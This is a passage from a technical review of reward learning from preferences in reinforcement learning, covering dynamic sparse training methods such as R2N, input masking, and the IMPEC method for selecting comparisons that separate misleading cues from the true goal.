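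| Mean of the noise | SAC with ANF | Dense SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,250 | 6,124 |
| 1 | 5,642 | 3,744 |
| −2 | 5,048 | 419 |
| 4 | 637 | −35 |

They conjecture that the noise weights still converge to zero, and they sketch a proof for a linear model with one relevant input. The sketch assumes that the relevant weight is already nearly correct and that the target has no constant part. Without the second assumption, the argument fails. If the output needs a constant c and nothing else in the model supplies it, the best weight on a noise input with mean μ and standard deviation 1 is cμ / (μ² + 1). This is 0 when μ = 0, but 0.24 when μ = 4 and c = 1. Networks normally have separate terms for constants, but 833 noise inputs with a mean of 4 can also produce one, and training may use them for this. Their weights would then stay away from zero, and their connections would not be removed.

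### Static sparsity, L1 and DropConnect

Muslimani and colleagues applied dynamic sparse training to reward models and compared it with three other methods that also reduce a network's dependence on its connections.

Static sparse training removes connections at random before training and never changes the pattern. It can't filter inputs, because real and noise features lose the same share of their connections. Any benefit must come from having fewer weights to train, which may be enough when there is little noise to filter. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random removal at the start is enough to make larger networks work much better in reinforcement learning.

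L1 regularisation adds λ · Σ|w| to the loss, where the sum covers the weights w and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so weak weights reach exactly zero.

DropConnect sets a new random subset of weights to zero each time the network computes an output. All the weights remain in the network and continue to be trained. The network can't rely on any single connection, but the method doesn't track which connections were useful.

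The hand example shows how the effects differ. Suppose that ordinary training on limited data gives the correct weights of 1.0 and 0.8, plus a weight of 0.05 on a noise input by chance. For independent inputs and squared error, one can calculate what the other methods would give:

| Method | R1 | R2 | Noise input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| L1 with λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |
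| DropConnect, zeroing 20% of weights and scaling up the rest | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| One removal step of dynamic sparse training | 1.00 | 0.80 | removed |

L1 subtracts 0.1 from every weight that is large enough, so it removes the noise but also weakens the real features. DropConnect multiplies all three weights by 0.8, so it doesn't separate the noise from the real features.

L1 regularisation fails on correlated distractors for the same reason that removing the smallest weights does. In the box example, a training lead of 4 requires a weight of 4 if the model uses only size, but a weight of 2 if it uses only colour. The smaller weight has a smaller penalty, so L1 favours a model that ignores size.

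### Masks that depend on the image

A fixed pattern of connections works for a list of sensor readings because each reading always arrives at the same input. In most images, the important object moves around, so methods for images usually compute a new mask for every frame. *MaDi* (2023) trains a small network that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, then multiplies the image by these numbers before the policy receives it.

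The masking network can itself fail on unfamiliar images. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with attention networks, which divide the image into patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the others. The networks were trained on 200 levels of each of ten video games and tested on new levels. Adding a MaDi-type pixel mask lowered the average return on new levels in six games and raised it in four.

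Their method removes links between patches instead. It decides whether to keep each link in the first layer from just two patches, so an unfamiliar object elsewhere in the image can't affect the decision. A penalty keeps the number of active paths through the network near a target, usually 5% of the maximum. The method beat the unmasked attention network in all ten games. In Dodgeball, where the player mainly has to watch its immediate surroundings, the return on new levels rose from 3.85 to 10.95. In Maze, where the route depends on most of the picture, it rose only from 4.88 to 5.41. Better generalisation explains only part of the Dodgeball result, because the return on the training levels also rose, from 5.33 to 13.24.

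### Testing inputs by experiment

*From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) also applies a mask to a list of features. It gives each input a gate that starts open, and trains the gates together with the network that estimates returns. Closed gates can reopen. Like SET and RigL, this method keeps inputs based on how much they help during training, so it can keep a distractor that helps only through a spurious correlation.

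Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) designed a test for such distractors in *Discovering What You Can Control*. Before training, the agent runs 80 episodes with a simple policy and 80 with random actions. For each input, the program measures the typical change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and checks whether it differs between the two sets of episodes. If it does, the agent's actions affect that input, and the mask keeps it. The test takes 32,000 steps.

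Liu and colleagues used harder distractors than Grooten's. Some varied over time like real joint readings, and others drifted as the episode progressed. They added 50 of these distractors to Cheetah-run and to a reaching task, then trained SAC for 300,000 steps on different selections of inputs. They made one selection using mutual information, which measures how strongly an input is statistically related to the actions.

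| Inputs given to the agent | Return, Cheetah-run | Return, reaching |
|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 12 |
| Selected by mutual information | 38 | 12 |
| Selected by the experiment | 479 | 929 |
| Real features only | 472 | 925 |

Selecting inputs by correlation was no better than using all of them, and in Cheetah-run it was worse. Another method selected the six inputs that best revealed the agent's past actions. In the reaching task, it picked four of the six real features and two distractors, and the return was just 28. Liu and colleagues blame the distractors, but leaving out two real features may have done more harm.

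These comparisons did not include dynamic sparse training, so it is unclear how ANF would cope with such distractors. The experiment also tests only whether the agent's actions can change an input, not whether the input matters for the task. It would discard a traffic light, which a car must obey but can't change. It would also keep the joint speed in Tien's Reacher, because the robot controls its own joints, even though rewarding that speed made the arm spin.

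## R2N: a reward model that rewires its inputs

Grooten's agents filtered out noise while learning from the true reward. When the reward is instead learned from comparisons, both the reward model and the policy receive the noise. Muslimani and colleagues applied dynamic sparse training to both in an algorithm called R2N (Robust-to-Noise). They released it in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. To their knowledge, nobody had rewired a reward model this way before.

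### The algorithm

In the reward model, R2N changes only the input layer:

1. Before training, remove 80% of the layer's connections at random.
2. Train on the teacher's answers with the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. After every 100 weight updates, remove the 20% of remaining connections whose weights are closest to zero.
4. Add the same number of connections in the empty places where the gradient of the loss is largest, and return to step 2.

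The last step is RigL's rule. Muslimani and colleagues chose it over SET's random regrowth because a reward model learns from labelled examples, and RigL had beaten SET on such problems. They took the 80% figure from ANF and tuned the other two settings, trying periods from 20 to 1,000 updates and replacement shares of 5%, 10% and 20%.

The period matters because a new connection needs time to grow. The reward model's optimiser, Adam, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, here 0.003, in each update. A new weight can therefore reach about 0.3 in 100 updates, but only about 0.06 in 20.

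In Cheetah-run, the reward model receives 171 state features, plus six action values if the actions enter the same layer. The published settings list 128 neurons per layer, which gives 177 × 128 = 22,656 possible connections. About 4,500 of them are active at any time, and each rewiring replaces about 900. The actual counts may be twice as large, because a plot in *Dynamic Sparsity for Robust Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024), a short summary of the work, has an axis running from about 50 to 100 connections per feature. This fits a layer of 256 neurons, where each input would start with about 51 connections on average, compared with about 26 in a layer of 128.

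The filter leaves some connections to noise at either width. The 17 original features and six action inputs make up 23 of the 177 inputs, so they can use at most 13% of the possible connections, but 20% are always active. At least 35% of the active connections must therefore lead to noise, and R2N has to keep their weights small.

The teacher compares answers in about 100 sessions, 5,000 steps apart, each using 1% of the budget. After every session, the reward model makes up to 50 passes through all the comparisons so far. With 1,000 comparisons in batches of 128, the model gets at most about 22,000 updates, or 220 rewirings. The sessions end at about step 500,000, and the reward model stays fixed for the second half of training. If the agent discovers a way to exploit the reward after that, the teacher can't correct it.

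R2N also rewires the input layers of the policy's networks (the actor and the critics), using ANF's settings. It isn't clear which rule places the new connections there. The full paper's settings list RigL, but Muslimani and colleagues name SET in the conference abstract.

### Returns on five noisy tasks

Muslimani and colleagues tested R2N on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with random numbers appended to the inputs. In one task, Cartpole-swingup, a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. In another, Humanoid-stand, a human-shaped robot must stand up.

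| Task | Original features | Features with padding | Noise share | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 5 | 51 | 90% | 400 |
| Walker-walk | 24 | 241 | 90% | 4,000 |
| Cheetah-run | 17 | 171 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Quadruped-walk | 78 | 260 | 70% | 4,000 |
| Humanoid-stand | 67 | 224 | 70% | 10,000 |

The paper prints 68 original features for the quadruped, presumably a misprint, because 78 / (1 − 0.7) = 260.

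They added R2N to PEBBLE and to two algorithms that extend it. SURF creates extra training examples by cropping segments and by letting the reward model label pairs about which it is very confident. RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward models disagree. The simulated teacher made no mistakes. The table shows the average final return over 14 runs, without R2N and then with it:

| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
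|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 660 → 717 (+9%) | 675 → 732 (+8%) | 681 → 735 (+8%) |
| Walker-walk | 341 → 455 (+34%) | 339 → 463 (+37%) | 284 → 411 (+45%) |
| Cheetah-run | 238 → 405 (+70%) | 202 → 411 (+103%) | 260 → 406 (+56%) |
| Quadruped-walk | 185 → 309 (+67%) | 190 → 266 (+40%) | 197 → 275 (+40%) |
| Humanoid-stand | 6.3 → 128 (+1,943%) | 6.2 → 141 (+2,165%) | 5.5 → 75 (+1,266%) |

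The percentage gains for Humanoid-stand are large because the ordinary algorithms learned almost nothing. A perfect agent would earn about 1,000 in any of these tasks, so a return of 128 is still poor. The gains in Walker-walk and Cheetah-run are more useful in practice, although these robots are also far from perfect.

All 15 gains are statistically significant in both final return and area under the learning curve. In Cheetah-run with PEBBLE, the average return over training rose from about 138 to 220. But SURF and RUNE are built on PEBBLE and performed much like it in these tasks, so the 15 pairings are closer to five experiments repeated with small variations than to 15 independent ones.

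In three of the five tasks, R2N also performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward with the same padding. Learning the reward from comparisons apparently reduced performance only slightly in those tasks.

In Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, the original features ended up with significantly more connections than the noise features, in both the reward model and the policy's networks. A reward for running depends mainly on forward speed, and many of a robot's joint readings have little to do with it, but Muslimani and colleagues call all the original features task-relevant. The counts therefore show that R2N can distinguish sensor readings from random padding, but not that it finds the causal features. The input that caused the failure in Tien's Reacher experiment was an ordinary joint speed, which would be classed as relevant under this measure.

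### Fixed sparse connections come close

Muslimani and colleagues also compared R2N with other ways of making a network sparse, adding each one to PEBBLE. The table shows final returns averaged over five runs. An asterisk marks a result significantly below R2N's.

| Task | R2N | Static sparsity | SET | DropConnect | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 730 | 738 | 729 | 720 | 690 |
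| Walker-walk | 435 | 368 | 329* | 253* | 340 |
| Cheetah-run | 385 | 377 | 404 | 219* | 240* |
| Quadruped-walk | 356 | 284 | 246 | 208 | 218 |
| Humanoid-stand | 155 | 81* | 44* | 8* | 8* |

Static sparsity can't direct connections towards useful inputs, yet in Cheetah-run it achieved about 95% of R2N's gain over PEBBLE, whose return was 238. R2N's final return was significantly higher in only three of ten comparisons with static sparsity and SET, and one of those three, against SET in Walker-walk, was borderline (p = 0.047). In the first version of the paper, Muslimani and colleagues wrote that moving the connections "does marginally improve performance" over static sparsity in Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, but the later version omits this remark.

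The evidence for rewiring is stronger when performance is measured over the whole of training. R2N had the largest area under the learning curve in all five tasks. If R2N and static sparsity were equally good, R2N would lead in all five only one time in 32. But most of the leads are small, and only those in Cheetah-run and Humanoid-stand are significant.

Five runs are too few to show that two methods are equal. R2N led static sparsity by 72 in Quadruped-walk, with a standard error (the typical error of the estimate) of about 76, so a real advantage of that size would usually go undetected.

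The small sample may also make R2N's lead in Humanoid-stand look larger than it is. R2N averaged 155 over these five runs but 128 over the 14 runs of the main experiment. With the larger sample, its lead over static sparsity shrinks from 73 to about 46, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the 5% threshold. Humanoid-stand is still the task where rewiring seems to help most.

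SET differs from R2N mainly in choosing new connections at random, so comparing the two tests whether RigL's use of gradients helps. SET did better in Cheetah-run and worse in Walker-walk and Humanoid-stand. Muslimani and colleagues take the learning curves as support for choosing RigL, but that support is weak outside Humanoid-stand.

### How much the reward model contributes

R2N rewires both the reward model and the policy's networks, and either change could explain the gains. Muslimani and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in Cheetah-run, with 90% noise, 1,000 comparisons and five runs per version. The last column is the area under the learning curve divided by the 200 evaluations.

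| Networks that R2N rewires | Final return | Average return over training |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PEBBLE) | 238 | 133 |
| Reward model only | 265 | 143 |
| Policy networks only | 327 | 166 |
| Both | 385 | 225 |

Rewiring only the reward model raised the final return by 27, with a standard error of about 33, so this experiment doesn't show that it helps on its own. Rewiring only the policy's networks raised the return by 89. Rewiring the reward model as well added another 57, which was significant. Rewiring the reward model therefore accounts for 27 to 57 of the total gain of 147, or roughly a fifth to two fifths.

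The two changes probably work better together because a dense policy can't make much use of a better reward. Grooten and colleagues had found that dense agents struggle in very noisy environments even when they receive the true reward. In Walker-walk, rewiring both parts also beat rewiring either one alone.

Muslimani and colleagues applied L1 regularisation and DropConnect only to the reward model and left the policy's networks dense, while R2N, SET and static sparsity changed both. L1 and DropConnect should therefore be compared with the version of R2N that rewires only the reward model. In Cheetah-run, that version scored 265, against 240 for L1 and 219 for DropConnect, with standard errors between 15 and 23. Neither lead is statistically significant. The paper also describes a search for good settings for R2N but mentions no such search for the competing methods.

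No experiment isolates the effect of the reward model. One test would give the reward model the padded state and the policy only the 17 original features, so that any difference in return would come from the reward. Another would combine a rewired policy with a reward model whose sparse connections stay fixed. Without such tests, it's hard to tell how much rewiring the reward model helps beyond making it sparse.

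### What more comparisons do not repair

Muslimani and colleagues varied the amount of noise in Cheetah-run, keeping the budget at 1,000 comparisons. The numbers of noise features below are calculated from the noise shares.

| Noise share | Noise features | R2N | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 710 | 765 |
| 20% | 5 | 757 | 737 |
| 50% | 17 | 737 | 678 |
| 70% | 40 | 598 | 474 |
| 90% | 154 | 385 | 238 |
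| 95% | 323 | 280 | 109 |

R2N's relative advantage grows with the noise, as expected from a noise filter. Its final return is significantly higher at 70% noise and above. With 323 noise features, it did about as well as PEBBLE did with 154.

Without noise, R2N did worse. The paper tests only whether R2N is better, and for the final return it reports p = 0.975. A test of whether R2N is worse would give p = 0.025, which would count as significant. An engineer who doesn't know whether the inputs are noisy would therefore take a small risk by using R2N. However, R2N did improve Humanoid-stand even without added noise, so part of its success there may have little to do with filtering random numbers. Sparsity could make that task easier to learn.

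They also kept the noise at 90% and changed the number of comparisons:

| Comparisons | R2N | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 373 | 176 |
| 200 | 499 | 187 |
| 400 | 380 | 228 |
| 1,000 | 385 | 238 |
| 2,000 | 415 | 267 |
| 4,000 | 434 | 263 |
| 10,000 | 416 | 277 |

R2N did better with 100 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 10,000, which saves a lot of work if the teacher is a person.

The best result came from 200 comparisons, which is strange because more answers from a perfect teacher shouldn't make the reward model worse. The gap between 499 and 380 is several times the reported standard errors. Perhaps something in the training schedule depends on the budget, or the standard errors understate how much groups of five runs vary. If they do, the gap of 57 between rewiring both parts and rewiring only the policy's networks would also be less reliable.

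Even with 10,000 comparisons, both algorithms stayed far below the 765 that PEBBLE reached with 1,000 comparisons in the noise-free task. If chance correlations in the reward model's data were the main problem, the extra comparisons should have removed most of it. By the formula from the first section, the largest chance correlation among 154 noise features falls from about 0.34 with 100 comparisons to about 0.03 with 10,000.

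Most of the remaining loss probably comes from the policy, which still has to choose actions based on 171 numbers, and from PEBBLE's exploration phase, which the padding also disrupts. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents trained on the true reward. Their distractors left the task unchanged, and a large enough policy could in principle learn to ignore them, but training was too short for it to do so. Padded tasks are therefore a rather indirect way to measure a reward model, because an agent can do badly in them even if its learned reward is nearly right.

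### Noise that behaves more like a sensor

Standard normal noise looks quite different from most sensor readings. In a harder test, Muslimani and colleagues drew each noise feature from the recorded values of a real one, as Grooten had done for policies. With 4,000 comparisons in Cheetah-run, R2N's return fell from 434 to 220 and PEBBLE's from 263 to 94. R2N also stayed ahead with 10,000 comparisons. In Walker-walk, R2N lost its advantage, and the two algorithms performed about equally with either number of comparisons.

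The evidence from Cheetah-run is a little weaker than it looks. The paper gives p = 0.001 for the difference in final return, but the printed averages and standard errors imply about 0.035. One of these figures is presumably a misprint, but the difference is significant either way.

Part of the damage may again come from the policy. Real readings often have a nonzero mean, and Grooten's policies did much worse when the noise had one too. A constant offset like this wouldn't affect a linear reward model, because both segments in a comparison have the same length, so the offset adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. In a neural reward model it cancels only approximately. A policy doesn't compare segments, so nothing cancels the offset there.

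The imitated features still jump to an unrelated value at every step, which makes them easy for a reward model to average out. Suppose a linear reward model gives a noise feature a weight of 0.1, and the feature has a standard deviation of 1. Over a 50-step segment, the random values largely cancel. The feature's contribution to the difference between two segments has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √(50 + 50) = 1

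Now suppose the feature takes a random value at the start of each segment and keeps it, like the temperature of a room. Its contributions add up over the 50 steps, and the standard deviation becomes

0.1 × 50 × √2 ≈ 7

Both features are independent of the teacher's preferences and equally likely to match them by chance. But the constant feature needs only a seventh of the weight to have the same effect on the predictions, and gradient descent favours inputs with a large scale. Most distractors in a house, such as colours and room temperatures, change slowly. R2N's tests include no slowly changing distractors, so its success against rapidly changing noise may overstate how well it would work in the toy room that motivated it.

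### People, images and changing relevance

Muslimani and colleagues name three limits of their study: the teacher was simulated, the inputs were lists of numbers instead of camera images, and each feature was either always relevant or always noise.

Researchers testing other methods have started to compare simulated and human teachers on the same tasks. Luu and colleagues trained agents from stored recordings of simulated robots and found that the average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5 when people replaced the simulated teacher. On one of the two walker datasets, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. These tasks had no added distractors, so the results provide little evidence about R2N.

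To test whether a distracted person misleads R2N, a human study would need distractors that people can see. In padded Cheetah-run, people would watch a video of the robot and never see the 154 random numbers, so their answers couldn't depend on them. A study there would mainly add human mistakes to the existing experiment. That could still matter, because in Tien's Feeding task, errors and distractors together did more harm than one would expect from either alone.

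R2N's fixed connections are less suited to images because a relevant object can appear at any pixel. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead compress each observation into a short internal description. Training requires this description to contain enough information to predict the reward and the next description, while its limited capacity encourages dropping everything else, such as a moving background. The method achieved the best results so far on a standard set of visually distracting tasks. It also worked on lists of numbers in a test with a simulated 100-link swimmer.

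But the agents in that work received their reward from the environment. If the reward came from a faulty reward model, the description would have to keep whatever that model uses. A colour that raises the learned reward would count as relevant, so the filter would preserve it.

The assumption of fixed relevance also looks doubtful for ordinary robot tasks. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports that, in common benchmarks, which inputs matter for predicting a robot's next state depends on the current state, with stable periods and then abrupt changes, for example when a foot touches the ground. The inputs that matter for a reward can also depend on the state. In Tien's Itch Scratching task, the force on the tool matters only while the tool touches the skin. If contact occurs in 2% of the steps, a connection that helps only during contact gets a useful gradient only in those steps. Its average gradient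 may be so small that R2N never adds it, or its weight so small that R2N soon removes it. Muslimani and colleagues suggest extending the method to tasks that change over time, but relevance can also change within a single episode.

### Why a correlated distractor should survive

All the noise in R2N's experiments was independent of the teacher's choices. Muslimani and colleagues did not test a distractor correlated with them, so the following argument about how R2N would handle one is untested.

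Return to the robot that should pick up a large box. Suppose its camera measures size imprecisely, so that the preferred box looks larger in 80% of the comparisons, while 95% of the preferred boxes are red. Each feature is higher by 1 in one segment than in the other. Before training, a linear reward model has only zero weights and gives both segments a 50% chance. If a feature is higher in the preferred segment in a share q of the comparisons, the average gradient for its weight has the size

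0.5 × |2q − 1|

| Feature | Share of comparisons in which it favours the preferred box | Size of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50% | 0, plus or minus about 0.05 with 100 comparisons |
| Measured size | 80% | 0.30 |
| Colour | 95% | 0.45 |

Based on these gradients, RigL would connect colour first, then size, and noise last. Training then increases the weight on colour fastest, which protects it when R2N removes the smallest weights. With 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, the random gradient for noise falls to about 0.016, but the gradient for colour stays at 0.45. R2N selects inputs by how well they help predict the teacher's answers, and colour helps predict them better than the feature the teacher cares about.

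In the two-input example of the previous section, removing the smaller weight disconnected size altogether. That is unlikely in R2N, because the input layer has thousands of connections and each feature can use only one per neuron, which leaves room for both size and colour. R2N would therefore probably rely on colour about as much as an ordinary reward model does.

Experiments on classification support part of this argument. *Complexity Matters* (2024) examined how networks learn a misleading cue alongside a real feature. When the cue was strongly correlated with the labels, the weights in the part of the network that used it stayed high even after long training. When the correlation was weak, at a setting of about 0.6, these weights shrank as the network learned the real feature. R2N might therefore remove a weakly correlated distractor, but it would probably keep the strongly correlated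 ones, which do the most damage when the correlation breaks.

One could test this by adding a single feature to Cheetah-run that tracks the true reward, with some error, until the teacher stops answering at step 500,000, and then becomes noise. The reward model doesn't change after that step, so the learned reward would continue to match the true reward if R2N had removed the feature, and diverge from it otherwise. One could check this by measuring the correlation between the two rewards, without having to work out whether the policy or the reward had failed.

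Removing connections can reduce a model's reliance on a correlated cue if they are chosen by a criterion other than weight size. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) argues that the difficulty is recognising the spurious weights, and that earlier attempts achieved only marginal gains because they had no sound way to do so.

Language models can supply outside information. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives a language model a description of the task and a list of features, and has it vote several times on whether each feature is relevant. If most votes are against a feature, the method restricts its weight, more strongly the more the votes agree. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a similar filter for a simulated arm with four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. The robot needed fewer corrective demonstrations to learn the reward than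 it did with the comparison methods. Such a filter could reject colour even if colour predicts the answers well, because the votes don't depend on the data. But the features need names that a language model can understand, and the simulated person in the arm experiment gave the irrelevant objects no weight. Hwang and colleagues get the missing information from the teacher, who gives a reason with each preference.

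Different data can also be enough. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with coloured images of handwritten digits, in which each digit usually had its own colour. An ordinary dense network trained on them relied heavily on colour. Zhang and colleagues then removed connections from the trained network and obtained a smaller one that recognised the digits accurately without extensive retraining. The dense network had also learned the shapes, but the researchers needed a separate set of images designed to find the connections that used them. For the robot, the equivalent would be comparisons that include large blue boxes and small red ones.

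## Choosing comparisons that separate the cue from the goal

A dataset may already contain a few recordings with large blue boxes and small red ones, among thousands in which size and colour agree, but a teacher has time to judge only a small share of the dataset. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied how a learner can find those few.

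They worked in the offline setting, where the recordings are fixed. Unlike PEBBLE's agent, the learner can't produce new behaviour, so it controls only which pairs the teacher judges. Once the reward model is finished, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to train a policy in the simulator. This tests the reward model better than training the policy offline would. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reports that on many benchmarks, agents trained only on stored data did about as well with a reward of zero everywhere as with the true reward.

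### Six gridworlds with a misleading cue

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Confusing Minigrid, in which an agent moves around a small grid:

| Task | Goal | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reach the goal cell | Calm water in a glass the agent carries |
| Dynamic Obstacles | The same, with obstacles appearing at random | Calm water |
| Lava | Reach the goal cell through a gap in a row of lava | Calm water |
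| Lava-Position | The same | The goal cell's usual location |
| Go to Door | Stand next to the right door out of four | The upper wall |
| Fetch | Pick up a key and not another object | Yellow |

The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stands still. A skilled agent walks to the goal and stops there, so calm water correlates with success in recordings of that agent. But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The environment is the same at test time, and calm water no longer predicts success only because the new policy can behave differently.

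In the last three tasks, the environment itself changes. The cue matches the goal in 90% of the training environments. At test time, the goal cell and the correct door can be in other places, and keys and other objects are equally likely to be any colour.

The recordings come from three stages of an agent's training: almost random, intermediate and expert. At most 10% of them have a low return, to match real collections, which contain few serious failures. This limit also makes the problem harder, because the evidence that calm water is not the goal comes from failures in which the agent stops in the wrong place.

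### Four recordings and one useful question

Suppose the true reward is either one point per step on a yellow tile or one point per step in the top row, where most of the yellow tiles are. The learner has four recordings:

| Recording | Steps on yellow | Steps in the top row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Both rules rank recording A best and recording D worst, so they give the same answer for five of the six possible comparisons. They differ only on B against C, where the colour rule ranks B higher and the position rule ranks C higher.

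Information gain puts a number on this. It measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. If the two rules are equally likely at the start and the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, the values are:

| Comparison | Chance that the teacher picks the first recording | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| B or C | 95% under the colour rule, 5% under the position rule | 0.72 bits |
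| A or B, A or C, B or D, C or D | 95% under one rule, 99.8% under the other | 0.02 bits |
| A or D | 99.99% under both | 0 bits |

If the teacher picks B over C, the probability of the colour rule rises from 50% to 95%. A learner that chose pairs at random would present this pair only one time in six.

### How IMPEC builds a ranking

The method that Chen and colleagues propose is called IMPEC, for Information-Guided Preference Chain. It ranks a selected group of recordings from best to worst:

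1. The teacher judges some random pairs, and the reward model trains on the answers. This model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.
2. The program draws ten sets of weights from these ranges, which gives ten slightly different reward models. For each unranked recording, it calculates where each model would place it in the ranking. It selects the recording with the largest information gain, which is one that the models place confidently but in different positions.
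3. The teacher compares this recording with ranked ones until its place is clear. Equally good recordings share a place.
4. The program derives a label for the new recording against every other one in the ranking. This relies on transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
5. The reward model trains on the enlarged set of labels, and the program returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

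Suppose IMPEC has already ranked A, B and D, in that order. C is a good choice to rank next because models that reward colour would place it between B and D, while models that reward position would place it between A and B. A search that starts in the middle of the ranking first asks the teacher to compare C with B, where the two kinds of model predict different winners. If B wins, the teacher then compares C with D, and C wins. Since A already ranks above B, the label "A beats C" follows without asking the teacher.

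IMPEC shortens the search by using the reward model's estimate of the new recording's return. It requests comparisons with the two ranked recordings nearest the ends of the estimated range, so a good estimate leaves few places to check. Even without this shortcut, repeated halving needs at most 119 answers to rank 30 recordings, the most used in the experiments. The finished ranking provides 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 labels if there are no ties.

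### Returns and failed runs

Every method received 300 answers in Empty, Dynamic Obstacles, Lava and Fetch, and 600 in the other two tasks. IMPEC used 150 or 400 of these answers for random pairs and the rest for ranking. It selected recordings only from those random pairs, so it could not find an exception that did not appear in them.

The table shows the average true return over five runs. Two of the competing methods actively choose single pairs. One uses information gain, and the other, volume removal, chooses pairs whose answers would rule out as many candidate reward weights as possible.

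| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value, IMPEC against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

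IMPEC had the highest average in five tasks, but only its lead in Lava-Position is significant at the usual 5% level. The paper's main text gives p-values of 0.1 or below for IMPEC, but the appendix lists higher values for Fetch and Go to Door. All four methods did badly in Go to Door. The results table includes no agent trained on the true reward, so it's unclear whether the learned rewards or the policy training caused the poor results.

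The averages combine runs that succeeded with runs that learned the wrong goal. In Lava, the standard deviation across runs was 12.83 with random pairs and 1.97 with IMPEC. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted failures, meaning runs with a final return of 10 or less, for several versions of the method:

| Version | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| IMPEC | 2 |
| IMPEC without derived labels | 3 |
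| IMPEC ranking random recordings | 4 |
| Information gain on single pairs, no ranking | 6 |
| Random pairs | 6 |

These counts are too small to establish much. The paper reports p = 0.082 for the difference between 2 and 6 failures, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.12. Still, choosing single pairs by information gain failed as often as choosing them at random, so active selection alone did not solve the problem here.

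Random pairs also work if there are enough of them. Some runs still failed with 900 answers, and the runs became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, a ratio based on its 150 random pairs. IMPEC used 300 answers in total, so it needed a fifth as many answers from the teacher.

### What transitivity adds

Deriving more labels from the teacher's answers can't rule out a reward function that already ranks all the judged pairs correctly. If the colour rule and the position rule both rank A above B and B above C, they also both rank A above C, so the derived label doesn't help tell them apart. This fits the small difference between 2 and 3 failures when IMPEC's derived labels were removed.

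Derived labels can still change what a network learns from the same answers. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a ranking contains information about the strength of preferences, since the gap between the best and the worst of three segments must exceed the other two gaps. They ranked randomly drawn segments of robot arm behaviour. With 500 answers and the standard exponential formula, ranking raised success from 10% to 23% at closing a box and from 51% to 58% at pulling a lever. With a linear formula, it raised success from 11% to 52% at the box task and from 70% to 96% at the lever task.

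Their tasks had no added distractors. Ranking covers fewer different segments than independent pairs do, which matters more when a misleading cue is present. Each answer produced about 11 labels, but 500 answers covered only about 237 different segments, while 500 independent pairs would have covered up to 1,000. If one segment in a hundred separated the cue from the goal, the ranking would contain two or three such segments on average, and the independent pairs up to ten.

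### One wrong answer, many wrong labels

Transitivity spreads errors too. Suppose a new recording is better than all 31 in a ranking. A binary search compares it with the 16th, 8th, 4th, 2nd and 1st. If the teacher gets only the first comparison wrong, the new recording lands just below the 16th, and the program adds 16 wrong labels. A single mistake at a later step adds 8, 4, 2 or 1. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

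However, the share of wrong labels doesn't necessarily rise. One mistake in five answers is an error rate of 20%, and it produces an average of 6.2 wrong labels out of 31 across the five steps, which is also 20%. The worst case is a new recording that belongs at either end, because one that belongs near the middle can't land as far from its proper place.

This may help explain why rankings worked well despite label noise in the robot arm tasks. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers. When both methods used the linear formula, ranking with 30% of the answers reversed still did better on the lever-pulling task than independent pairs with no errors.

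But all the wrong labels concern the same recording. If only that recording separates the cue from the goal, a single mistake can turn most of the evidence against the cue into evidence for it. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low in their experiments and list sensitivity to errors as a limitation of IMPEC.

### When the learner is confidently wrong

Information gain depends on what the learner already believes. In the example above, comparing B with C was worth 0.72 bits because the two rules were equally likely. If the learner is already 99% sure of the colour rule, the same comparison is worth only 0.04 bits. A misleading cue can make the learner this confident because most of the early answers agree with it.

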